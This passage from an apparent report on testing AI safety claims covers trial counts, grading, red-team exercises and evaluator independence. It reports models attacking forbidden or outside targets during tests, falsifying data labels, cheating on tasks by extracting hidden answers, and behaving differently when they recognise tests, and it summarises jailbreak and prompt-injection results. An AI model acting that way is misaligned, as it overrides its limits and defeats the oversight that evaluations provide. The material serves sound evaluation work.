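The testers had disabled the system-level safeguards on the leading American models to measure their full ability, so the results do not show that the public could get more hacking help from those models than from Kimi K3. The assessment did not test the safeguards on the models' public versions. Kimi K3 was weaker, but its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. OpenAI (2026) similarly warned in August that some outside cyber tests of its models lower the safeguards and so do not show how the public versions ordinarily behave.

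Claim A is about safeguards, but its developer should also run a capability test. Suppose Model X could not carry out 1,200 of the 3,000 test requests even with its safeguards removed. Its failure to help with those 1,200 would not be evidence that the safeguards work. The testers can identify such requests by first sending all 3,000 to a version without safeguards, and can then report the results for the other 1,800 separately.

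### Writing the tasks

Claim A covers requests "drawn from a written list of types", so the testers need that list and a rule for drawing from it. They might choose ten types of request and write 300 of each. The mix of types affects the overall failure rate. If Model X fails on 1 in 100 requests of one type and never on the other nine, its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but the relevant rate for a criminal who wants that one kind of help is 1 in 100.

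The difficulty of the test requests also affects what a result can show. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A hard set is useful for comparing two models, because both would get nearly full marks on an easy one. It cannot show how often a model fails in real use, but it can support an upper limit on that failure rate if someone shows that real requests are no harder to refuse.

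Tasks can also miss the risk they are supposed to measure. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack computers outside its assigned target, as OpenAI's models had done in an earlier incident. It planted an easier, forbidden target in the infrastructure surrounding some very difficult hacking exercises. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that the test covered only two planted services and did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

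UK AISI's test of the same model, which OpenAI's system card also reports, supported this caution. The institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs it created fake identities and tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The measured rate was therefore 0%, 0.4% or 12%, depending on the scenario and a few words of instruction. UK AISI noted that it had tested only a narrow range of behaviours. Astra also often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and the institute could not yet determine how much this affected the model's actions.

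If a model saw the test items or close copies of them during training, its score partly reflects memory. In a capability test, this makes the model look more able than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. In a safeguards test, it makes the model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular requests but not others like them. Testers therefore try to use items the model cannot have seen. CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which were not public, including a software engineering test CAISI had built itself. OpenAI wrote some of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training. It also took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking program that had produced none of the training data. The developer of Model X should write new requests, keep them private, and save some for testing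 the next version.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that Model X gives no usable help in the whole test. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and the number of trials limits how far above. If the true rate is p, one trial comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

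(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

With 300 clean trials, the bound is 0.99%, so the developer can claim a rate "below 1%" and nothing stronger. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs 2,995 clean trials. The bound means that if the real rate were at that level or higher, a test of this size would come out clean at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

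A failure or two raises the bound considerably:

| Independent trials | Upper bound with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.57% | 2.08% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.158% | 0.21% |
| 5,000 | 0.060% | 0.095% | 0.126% |

If a model fails once in 3,000 trials, the test no longer supports Claim A, but it does not refute it. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would fail three times on average, and seven or more times in only about 3% of such tests. A sensible plan might therefore treat zero failures as support, seven or more as refutation, and anything in between as inconclusive.

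A test that allows no failures can also reject a good model. If Model X failed once in 3,000 requests, a third of the allowed rate, it would have only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. With 10,000 trials, the developer could allow up to four failures and still keep the bound below 1 in 1,000, and the same model would pass about 76% of the time.

The developer has to write down the number of trials and the pass mark before sending the first request. Suppose it plans 3,000 trials with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 4,750 trials, where one failure would be acceptable. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance from 5% to about 7.6%. If the developer instead runs the 3,000-trial test up to five times, with new requests each time, and publishes the best result, the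 chance is about 23%. A checker therefore needs to know about every run, including abandoned ones.

Setting the threshold early also forces the developer to decide what a score would mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. One invented example is a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, with a threshold of 60%, the score of human novices. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, since answering the questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. For the same reason, a score above 60% is only weak evidence of danger and calls for further tests.

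### Why 3,000 prompts may not be 3,000 trials

The formula holds only if the trials are independent. Test writers often produce a large set of requests by rewording a small one, and a model that refuses a request will probably refuse it again in slightly different words. Suppose the 3,000 requests for Model X are 300 requests, each worded ten ways. If all ten versions of a request always get the same result, the test contains only 300 independent trials and supports only the claim that the rate is below 1%.

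Real cases usually lie in between. Survey statisticians use a rule of thumb that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions of each request and r measures how closely their results are correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten versions and r = 0.5, the 3,000 trials count as about 545 independent ones, and the bound is 0.55%. A test with no failures provides no data for estimating r, so the testers would have to estimate it from a weaker model, or from Model X with some of its safeguards off. NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should analyse results with an explicit statistical model, which would make visible assumptions such as how the trials are related.

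Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. For two of those days, it could run the model in high volume and read its reasoning. In one of the six simulated environments it used, a research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of missing this behaviour. When told in the prompt that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

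By the formula, 20,000 clean runs put the rate below about 1 in 6,700. But these runs all repeated one task, so the bound applies only to that task with those prompts. It is weak evidence about whether Astra would falsify data in other kinds of research. A more general estimate requires more varied tasks, because repeating the same task only makes the estimate for that task more precise.

### Elicitation and running the test

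A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not elicit it. Elicitation includes the tools, the prompts, and the amount of computing the model may use on each attempt. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable models appeared and how fast the best ones seemed to be improving. Anyone claiming that a model cannot do something therefore has to show that the testers made a serious effort to help it succeed.

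In their assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI gave the model ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had a 73% chance of seeing no success and might have reported that the model could not complete the attack.

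One success is enough to show that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone gives it initial access. It does not show that the model could break into a well-run company, because the simulation had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a deliberately built attack route. The agencies reported these limits and said that the way Moonshot hosted the model had restricted them to a selection of tests.

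In a safeguards test, elicitation means how hard the testers try to get past a refusal. For Claim A, each trial should be a whole conversation in which the tester rephrases a refused request up to a fixed number of times, say five. If the testers moved on after the first refusal, the result would apply only to criminals who give up at once. Testers should use red-teaming to look for the cleverest possible attack.

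The requests should go through the public app with its usual safeguards on. OpenAI ran many of its tests of Astra without the system-level safeguards because it wanted the underlying model to meet its standard unaided. That is a good reason, but rates from such tests could not support a claim like Claim A. A well-planned test can also be run with the wrong settings. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a set of health benchmarks because it had misconfigured the tests. A developer needs to keep the settings for each run, or nobody will be able to find such a mistake.

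Testers also have to contain the model. Both AI companies and UK AISI have had trouble with this. UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testers often have to give up some realism to make a test safer, for example by cutting off internet access.

### Grading the answers

Someone has to decide which of Model X's answers were usable help. One expert would need 400 hours to read all 3,000 conversations at eight minutes each. Developers often have another model grade the answers instead, and its mistakes can make the result too high or too low.

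If the grader recognises only 80% of usable answers and finds none in 3,000, the bound on the true rate is about 0.125% instead of 0.1%, and the developer needs roughly 3,750 clean trials to support Claim A. If the grader also raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless answers, a perfect model would produce about 15 apparent failures in 3,000 trials, enough to refute the claim. A person can correct these false alarms by rereading the 15 conversations in an afternoon, but missed failures are much harder to find because they are among the thousands of answers that the grader passed.

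When failures are rare, a grader's overall agreement with human experts on a random sample is nearly useless as a check, though it is reasonable for most tests and McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report it. If 1 answer in 1,000 is usable, a grader that marks every answer as unusable agrees with the experts 99.9% of the time. A better check is to collect usable answers from the version of Model X without safeguards and see how many the grader catches. If it catches all of 100 varied examples, the same formula puts its miss rate below about 3%. The developer should also state which model did the grading, since McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised models from their own family and scored them more favourably.

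The grading rules also have to cover answers that a model got by cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, with access to the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR used its standard software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

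METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. METR published all three figures, as a careful tester should, but did not consider any of them a robust measurement. Choosing a rule in advance stops a tester from picking the most convenient number, but it doesn't make the measurement more reliable.

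METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but part of the evidence for it came from the developer. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. UK AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem is not limited to one model.

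### When a model recognises the test

All of these calculations depend on sub-claim A5 of the safety case, that Model X behaves the same in public use as in tests. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Suppose that Model X recognised nine out of every ten trials as tests and refused in all of those, whatever it would have done otherwise. A clean run of 3,000 trials would then include only about 300 that are evidence about ordinary use, and the developer could claim only "below 1%".

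Testers look for signs that a model recognises it is being tested in the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Apollo found such signs in 41.1% of its samples from Astra at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because recognition was so common and testing time so short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

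The model may still have recognised the test in the remaining samples, because it need not write down everything that affects its behaviour. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory. Its researchers kept the tasks the same and changed who the model seemed to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning, but newer ones no longer did, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

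Making tests more like real use helps to some extent. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). A judge comparing an Astra simulation with the original picked the simulation as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is fairly good evidence of an improvement over the previous model, but weaker evidence about the absolute rate of serious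 misbehaviour among customers, who use the model differently from OpenAI's engineers.

### What a published result must disclose

Readers cannot check any of this if the developer publishes only a score. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists the necessary details as 28 criteria in six groups. The researchers refined the criteria with comments from 23 experts in government, industry, universities and civil society. The standard is for biological and chemical benchmarks, but they expect that extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly straightforward. The table condenses the six groups and adds what a report on Claim A might contain.

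| Group | What the report should disclose | For Claim A |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger that the test concerns, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample item | The ten types of request, the pass mark and its date, and one request with the dangerous parts blacked out |
| Construction and grading | The number and format of items, the origin of the grading rules, who or what graded, and how reliably | How many requests are distinct and how many are rewordings; the share of known harmful answers that the grader caught |
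| Elicitation | The exact version, the active safeguards and the methods for bringing out performance | Version 2.1 in the public app, with up to five rephrasings |
| Performance | Typical scores, uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions | Failures in total and by type, the upper bound, all abandoned runs, and the results without safeguards |
| Baseline | Human performance, or another comparison and the reason for using it | The previous version's results on the same requests |
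| Interpretation | The conclusion and what would refute it, predictions about future performance, the time allowed for interpretation before launch, and notable disagreements | Why the requests resemble real ones, signs that the model recognised the test, and any objections from the testers |

A model report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and the information has to be in the report itself so that readers don't have to search other papers. The Kimi K3 assessment is not a developer's report, but it would do well on several of these criteria. It states the number of tasks, the token limit, which models had their safeguards off and how uncertain the main scores are. However, it ranks Kimi K3 against other models without specifying a score that would count as dangerous.

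The wording of the conclusion matters as much as the details behind it. UK AISI attaches conditions to its estimates of how long a cyber task models can complete. One estimate of how fast that length is growing applies to a success rate of 80% and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and another result holds only for tasks "similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". A developer could write similarly about Model X: "In 3,000 distinct conversations of the listed types, with up to five rephrasings, version 2.1 in the public app gave no usable help that our grader detected." The developer would then state the bound and the grader's miss rate. A customer could work out from this what the developer had and had not tested.

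STREAM assesses only how well a test is reported. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if the test is badly flawed, as long as it gives outside reviewers enough information to find the flaws. They also accept that some details would be dangerous to publish, such as requests that could teach people how to make a weapon. A developer can still get credit for these details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the model report.

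## What red-teaming can and cannot show

The testers of Claim A choose their 3,000 conversations in advance and send all of them, however Model X responds. A red team instead adapts as a criminal would, dropping methods that fail and repeating those that work. Red teams that test a model's safeguards mostly look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting help that the safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in some field, so an attacker who has one can reuse it for further requests.

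### How an exercise runs

The organisers begin with a threat model, which describes who the attackers are, what they want and what they can use. Claim A covers only ordinary users without specialised attack tools. A gang with its own attack software and fifty accounts would fall under a different threat model. If a red team playing the gang breaks Model X, Claim A may still be true.

The rules then specify which version the team attacks, which safeguards are on and what counts as success. They also limit what the team may do with its results. A team that gets Model X to write ransomware, for example, must not test it on a real company and needs to know who may see the code and whom to warn.

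The red team needs people who are good at getting around safeguards and people who know enough about hacking to judge whether an answer would work. Few testers have both skills, and without the second, a team may report a serious failure when the model has only produced nonsense that sounds confident.

Before testing starts, the organisers also set a budget of hours, money, computing power and accounts, and write a severity scale. Without a scale set in advance, the company will be tempted to grade embarrassing findings as minor. For Model X, a single usable answer that the team cannot reproduce might count as low severity, and a repeatable jailbreak for one type of request as high. A universal jailbreak that an ordinary user could copy would be critical.

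*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of such an exercise. In the summer of 2026, the researchers, who work with the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, attacked the flagship models of four companies. Like any paying customer, they could only send messages and read the replies. They tried to get the models to help with chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, explosive and cyber attacks. To do this, they combined 67 techniques, most of which they had adapted from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose 500 more.

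Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI used three rounds. It first tried each attack on eight harmful requests per field. If the attack worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those, on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the full set in one or more fields. FAR.AI also estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak by random search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the lower limit of this cost for the two strongest models.

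| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the red-teamer | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

One person's experience raised the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.5 from 6% to 77%. A report that doesn't identify who carried out the attacks therefore omits a factor that can change the result more than tenfold.

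The true counts are probably higher. Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against 600 human-labelled answers and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If that rate held everywhere, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal. However, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The labellers were red-teamers, not chemists or biologists, and they judged only whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess.

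Companies can use red-team findings to fix vulnerabilities. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publishing the public one. UK AISI reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and helped to fix critical ones. The red team then has to attack again, because a fix may block only the exact wording the company was shown. An update can also move the weakness elsewhere. The expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other field Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

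A technical problem can make a retest inconclusive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI for the retest had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the final configuration.

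### Experts, programs and crowds

Companies can hire an expert team, run automated attacks, enter a public competition or offer a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who reports a flaw. Each method tends to find different flaws.

| Approach | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert team | New or complicated attacks, and failures that only a specialist would recognise | Ideas that its few members do not have, and attacks that take longer than the contract |
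| Automated attacks | Weak spots that appear over thousands of cheap variations, and old failures that return after an update | Attacks that need a new idea, and failures that the grader does not recognise |
| Public competition | A wide variety of attacks, and differences between models under the same rules | Anything outside the set scenarios, and fields too dangerous to open to the public |
| Bug bounty | Flaws in the real product that somebody considers worth the reward | Flaws that take more work than the reward justifies, or that criminals would pay more for |

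*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes what was then the largest public red-teaming competition, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The company Gray Swan AI hosted it, and UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored it. The organisers set up 22 models as agents, which could use simulated tools as well as answer questions. They wrote 44 scenarios in which an agent had rules to follow, such as not disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants, who did not know which model they were attacking, tried to make the agents break these rules. AI systems judged the attempts, and human experts decided appeals. Prizes totalled $171,800.

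Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempted attacks, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. The paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. Anyone comparing two red-team results needs to know which rate each one uses. Attacks hidden in material the agent read while working, such as a web page or an email, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

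Every model broke every kind of rule that participants attacked, so the competition refuted any claim that one of these agents always followed its rules. It was less reliable for ranking the models. OpenAI's o3 joined after participants had already practiced for weeks, which may have inflated its failure rate.

Later competitions produced lower attack success rates for the best models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and all 13 sometimes failed. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios differed from those of 2025, so comparing the two sets of figures does not measure progress. Gray Swan now holds such competitions regularly, and a company can enter each new model. There were four rounds between April and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model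 Technical Report* (2026).

Crowds also notice things that a small expert team would miss. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a Singapore challenge that looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. A few security specialists would struggle to judge whether an answer is insulting in each of them.

Anthropic's bug bounty figures for Claude Fable 5 are a useful example because they include the effort spent. SC Media reports that participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. That is about 100 attempts an hour, so many were probably automated or very quick. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked only on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and closer to legitimate security work. A separate firm, 10a Labs, spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with an older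 model behind Fable's safeguards and did not succeed.

These results are favorable to Anthropic, and they are compatible with the 5.4% success rate of the automated attacker described earlier. That attacker was unusually persistent and targeted one task at a time, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on many.

### Finding a failure and finding none

Suppose the developer claimed that Model X *never* writes working ransomware. One reproducible failure would refute the claim, no matter who found it or how long it took. A failure is reproducible if someone else can follow the team's notes, using the same model version and settings, and get it again. A model's answers can vary between tries, so a jailbreak may work only three times out of ten, and the notes should include that rate.

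If the team finds nothing, the result shows only that this team failed with this budget. The formula for a clean test of 3,000 trials does not help, because it requires a fair sample of the requests the claim covers, and red-teamers pick whatever they think will work. FAR.AI could calculate a minimum cost for the two models it did not break only because a program had drawn 1,000 attacks at random from a defined pool. The figure applies only to attacks in that pool, which excluded every attack that adjusts to the model's replies.

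Attacks of that kind, called adaptive attacks, can reverse a result. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Most of the original studies had reported that almost no attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues let their attackers study each defence and revise their attempts, and more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Two of the defences had stopped 99% of a standard set of fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time.

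The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected group of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every one. The comparison favors the humans a little, since it sets hundreds of people against one program. Still, a company that relies only on automated attacks is probably missing failures that people would find.

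The study does not show that 90% of attacks on a commercial product would succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately, while large developers usually combine several. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it took. They concluded that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A developer who reports that attackers failed to break a defence should state how hard they tried.

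### Effort as a measure

If skilled attackers nearly always succeed eventually, the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The report compares how long the institute's experts took to find one for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The first model took them 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

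The increase to seven hours is about fortyfold and rules out most casual attackers, but it applies only to that field. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that published only the five-hour figure would be accurate about the best-defended part of its product but would leave out the weaker parts. Times also varied between different companies' models, from around 30 minutes to around five hours.

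Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who attacks and on luck, since the same team might find the same flaw in two hours or in twelve. The institute's attackers have improved along with the defences, so six hours in 2026 may reflect stronger safeguards than six hours in 2025. Attack time excludes the years the experts spent developing their skills. It is measured only until the model complies, whether or not its answer is accurate or a novice could use it.

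Cost in dollars has similar problems. FAR.AI's $58 figure is for an attacker who already owns its toolkit, so it is not what a criminal would pay. Both measures are much better for comparing models that the same team attacked under the same rules than for deciding whether one model is safe enough.

### A thousand attempts at Model X

Suppose Model X's true failure rate is right at Claim A's limit of 1 in 1,000, and one attacker has 1,000 conversations, about eleven a day over the 90 days that the claim covers. If the attempts are independent, each fails with probability 0.999, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

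1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10%, and with 3,000 it is about 95%. A rate slightly below the limit would satisfy the claim but hardly change these figures. So Claim A can be true even if a persistent attacker would probably get through. A bank reading "fewer than 1 in 1,000" should ask how many attempts attackers are likely to make.

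Getting through once may not be enough, though. If an attack takes 100 usable answers, as in the uplift example earlier, independent attempts at this rate would require about 100,000 conversations. Few people would persist that long. This is why red teams look for universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse to get as many answers as they want.

Real attempts are not independent, so the 63% could be far too high or far too low. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 wordings of a request always works on Model X and the others never do. Someone who picks one wording at random and repeats it has a 0.1% chance of success, however many times they try. Someone who tries 1,000 wordings at random has a 63% chance, and someone who copies a working one from a forum succeeds on the first attempt.

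Attackers also learn from each refusal. As *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains, they can work out where a defence is weak and revise the next attempt. The hundredth attempt may therefore have a much better chance than the first. Attacks can also carry over to other models. In the 2025 competition, attacks that beat the more robust models often beat the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A bank that buys a second model as a backup may find that the same attack breaks both.

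The developer can make later attempts harder. OpenAI, for example, may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that its monitoring links to cyber misuse. If the developer of Model X closed an attacker's account after 50 malicious conversations, the chance of success per account would fall to about 5%, and the attacker would need 20 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. A red team whose account can't be closed will not encounter this defence, so it should record when the developer would have locked it out.

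Once a jailbreak becomes public, it can make a true claim false even if the model hasn't changed. If 1 in every 500 malicious conversations with Model X used a copied wording that always worked, those conversations alone would push the failure rate to 2 in 1,000, twice the limit. The developer should list "no working jailbreak in public circulation" among the validity conditions of Claim A and assign somebody to watch for such jailbreaks.

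### What a red-team report must contain

A report on Model X can serve as evidence if it gives a reader at least the following:

- **Target.** The version, the safeguards that were on, and any difference from what the public gets.
- **Threat model and rules.** Who the team was playing, what counted as success, and which attacks or topics were off limits.
- **Team.** Its size and skills, who paid it, and what it knew about the safeguards.
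- **Effort.** Hours, attempts, accounts and computing power actually spent, for each field separately.
- **Findings.** Every failure by severity, with the scale and the date on which somebody wrote it, the time to the first success, and how often each failure recurs.
- **Fixes and retest.** What the developer changed, who attacked the new version, for how long, and what they found.
- **Control over the text.** Who could delay, edit or veto the report.

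The developer should leave out the attacks themselves. It can give those to a government institute or an auditor, who can confirm that they exist and that the fixes stop them.

With these details, even a negative result is informative. A customer can learn roughly what kind of attacker Model X has withstood from "Four specialists spent 160 hours on version 2.1 in the public app and found no universal jailbreak for cyber requests", but not from "Extensive red-teaming found no critical issues". Published reports often fall in between, as with UK AISI's six hours. OpenAI reported that its final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks that outside red-team campaigns had found, but it did not give the size of those teams or the hours they worked. That result covers only known attacks, so a fresh search might have found others. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence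 of a "critical severity jailbreak" in Fable 5.1. A reader needs the severity scale to know what may have turned up below critical.

An undisclosed budget is probably the easiest sign to spot of an exercise run for show, because a company that paid for serious work has good reason to mention it. A missing retest is another sign, especially when the report describes the flaws as fixed. It is also suspicious if the team was given only the best-defended topics, or if its contract ended before it could attack the final version. None of these proves bad faith, since a small company may have run out of time, but the report is weak evidence either way.

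Suppressed findings are harder to detect. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information, and that readers can rarely tell from public accounts whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. A contract signed before the attacks begin can address this. It can let the developer remove dangerous details and take, say, 90 days to fix the flaws, after which the team may publish its conclusions without the developer's approval. Researchers who attack a product without a contract depend on legal protection instead. The red-team report should also disclose every other red-team exercise that the developer commissioned on the same version, just as abandoned test runs should be disclosed.

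## Who does the checking and what they are allowed to see

FAR.AI's researchers attacked models with no more access than a paying customer has. METR saw much more of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. A checker needs enough access to find problems and enough independence to report them. Deep access can reduce that independence, because a developer usually grants it through a contract that may also give the developer some control over the checker.

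### What makes a checker independent

The developer of Model X would normally choose its own evaluator, which can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose Model X is a borderline case and five evaluators would each independently have an even chance of passing it. If the developer picks one blindly, the model has a 50% chance of passing. If it can sound out all five and hire the most favourable, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor in this way.

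Payment creates a similar pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators from taking payment that depends on their findings and from doing other significant business with the developer. An evaluator paid a flat fee meets the first condition but may still hope for next year's contract, so the letter also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

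An evaluator that takes no money from a developer is still under pressure, because it needs the developer's permission to see the next model. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists future access among the sources of leverage that AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, cannot address. Some evaluators depend less on this access than others. In the discussion under *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, writes that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten the group's existence. The same loss would likely threaten the existence of an organisation that only tests unreleased models.

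A developer that sets the scope of an audit can leave out the weakest parts of its product. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may take a narrow favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. If the contract does not allow that, the evaluator can at least publish what it asked to examine and what the developer refused.

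The contract also determines who controls the report. A developer can fairly ask to remove dangerous details, as in a red-team contract, and to correct factual errors, but it does not need a veto. Under the terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, a developer could make redactions only within a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and evaluators could speak directly to the company's board. The exception for intellectual property needs watching, because a company could apply it to almost any embarrassing detail of how it trained a model. A contract for Model X could require the published report to mark each cut and give the reason, and could send disputed cuts to someone neither side employs. It should also let the evaluator publish the contract's main terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers currently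 grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

A checker should not judge its own work. A firm that helped design Model X's filters has a reason to find that they work. This rule is harder to apply in AI than in accounting, because the red team that found a flaw is often the best team to test the repair. That team can do the retest as long as it didn't also design or sell the repair. People keep such ties when they change jobs, so Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods in both directions between developers and auditors, along with compulsory disclosure of financial relationships.

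### The Gujarat experiment

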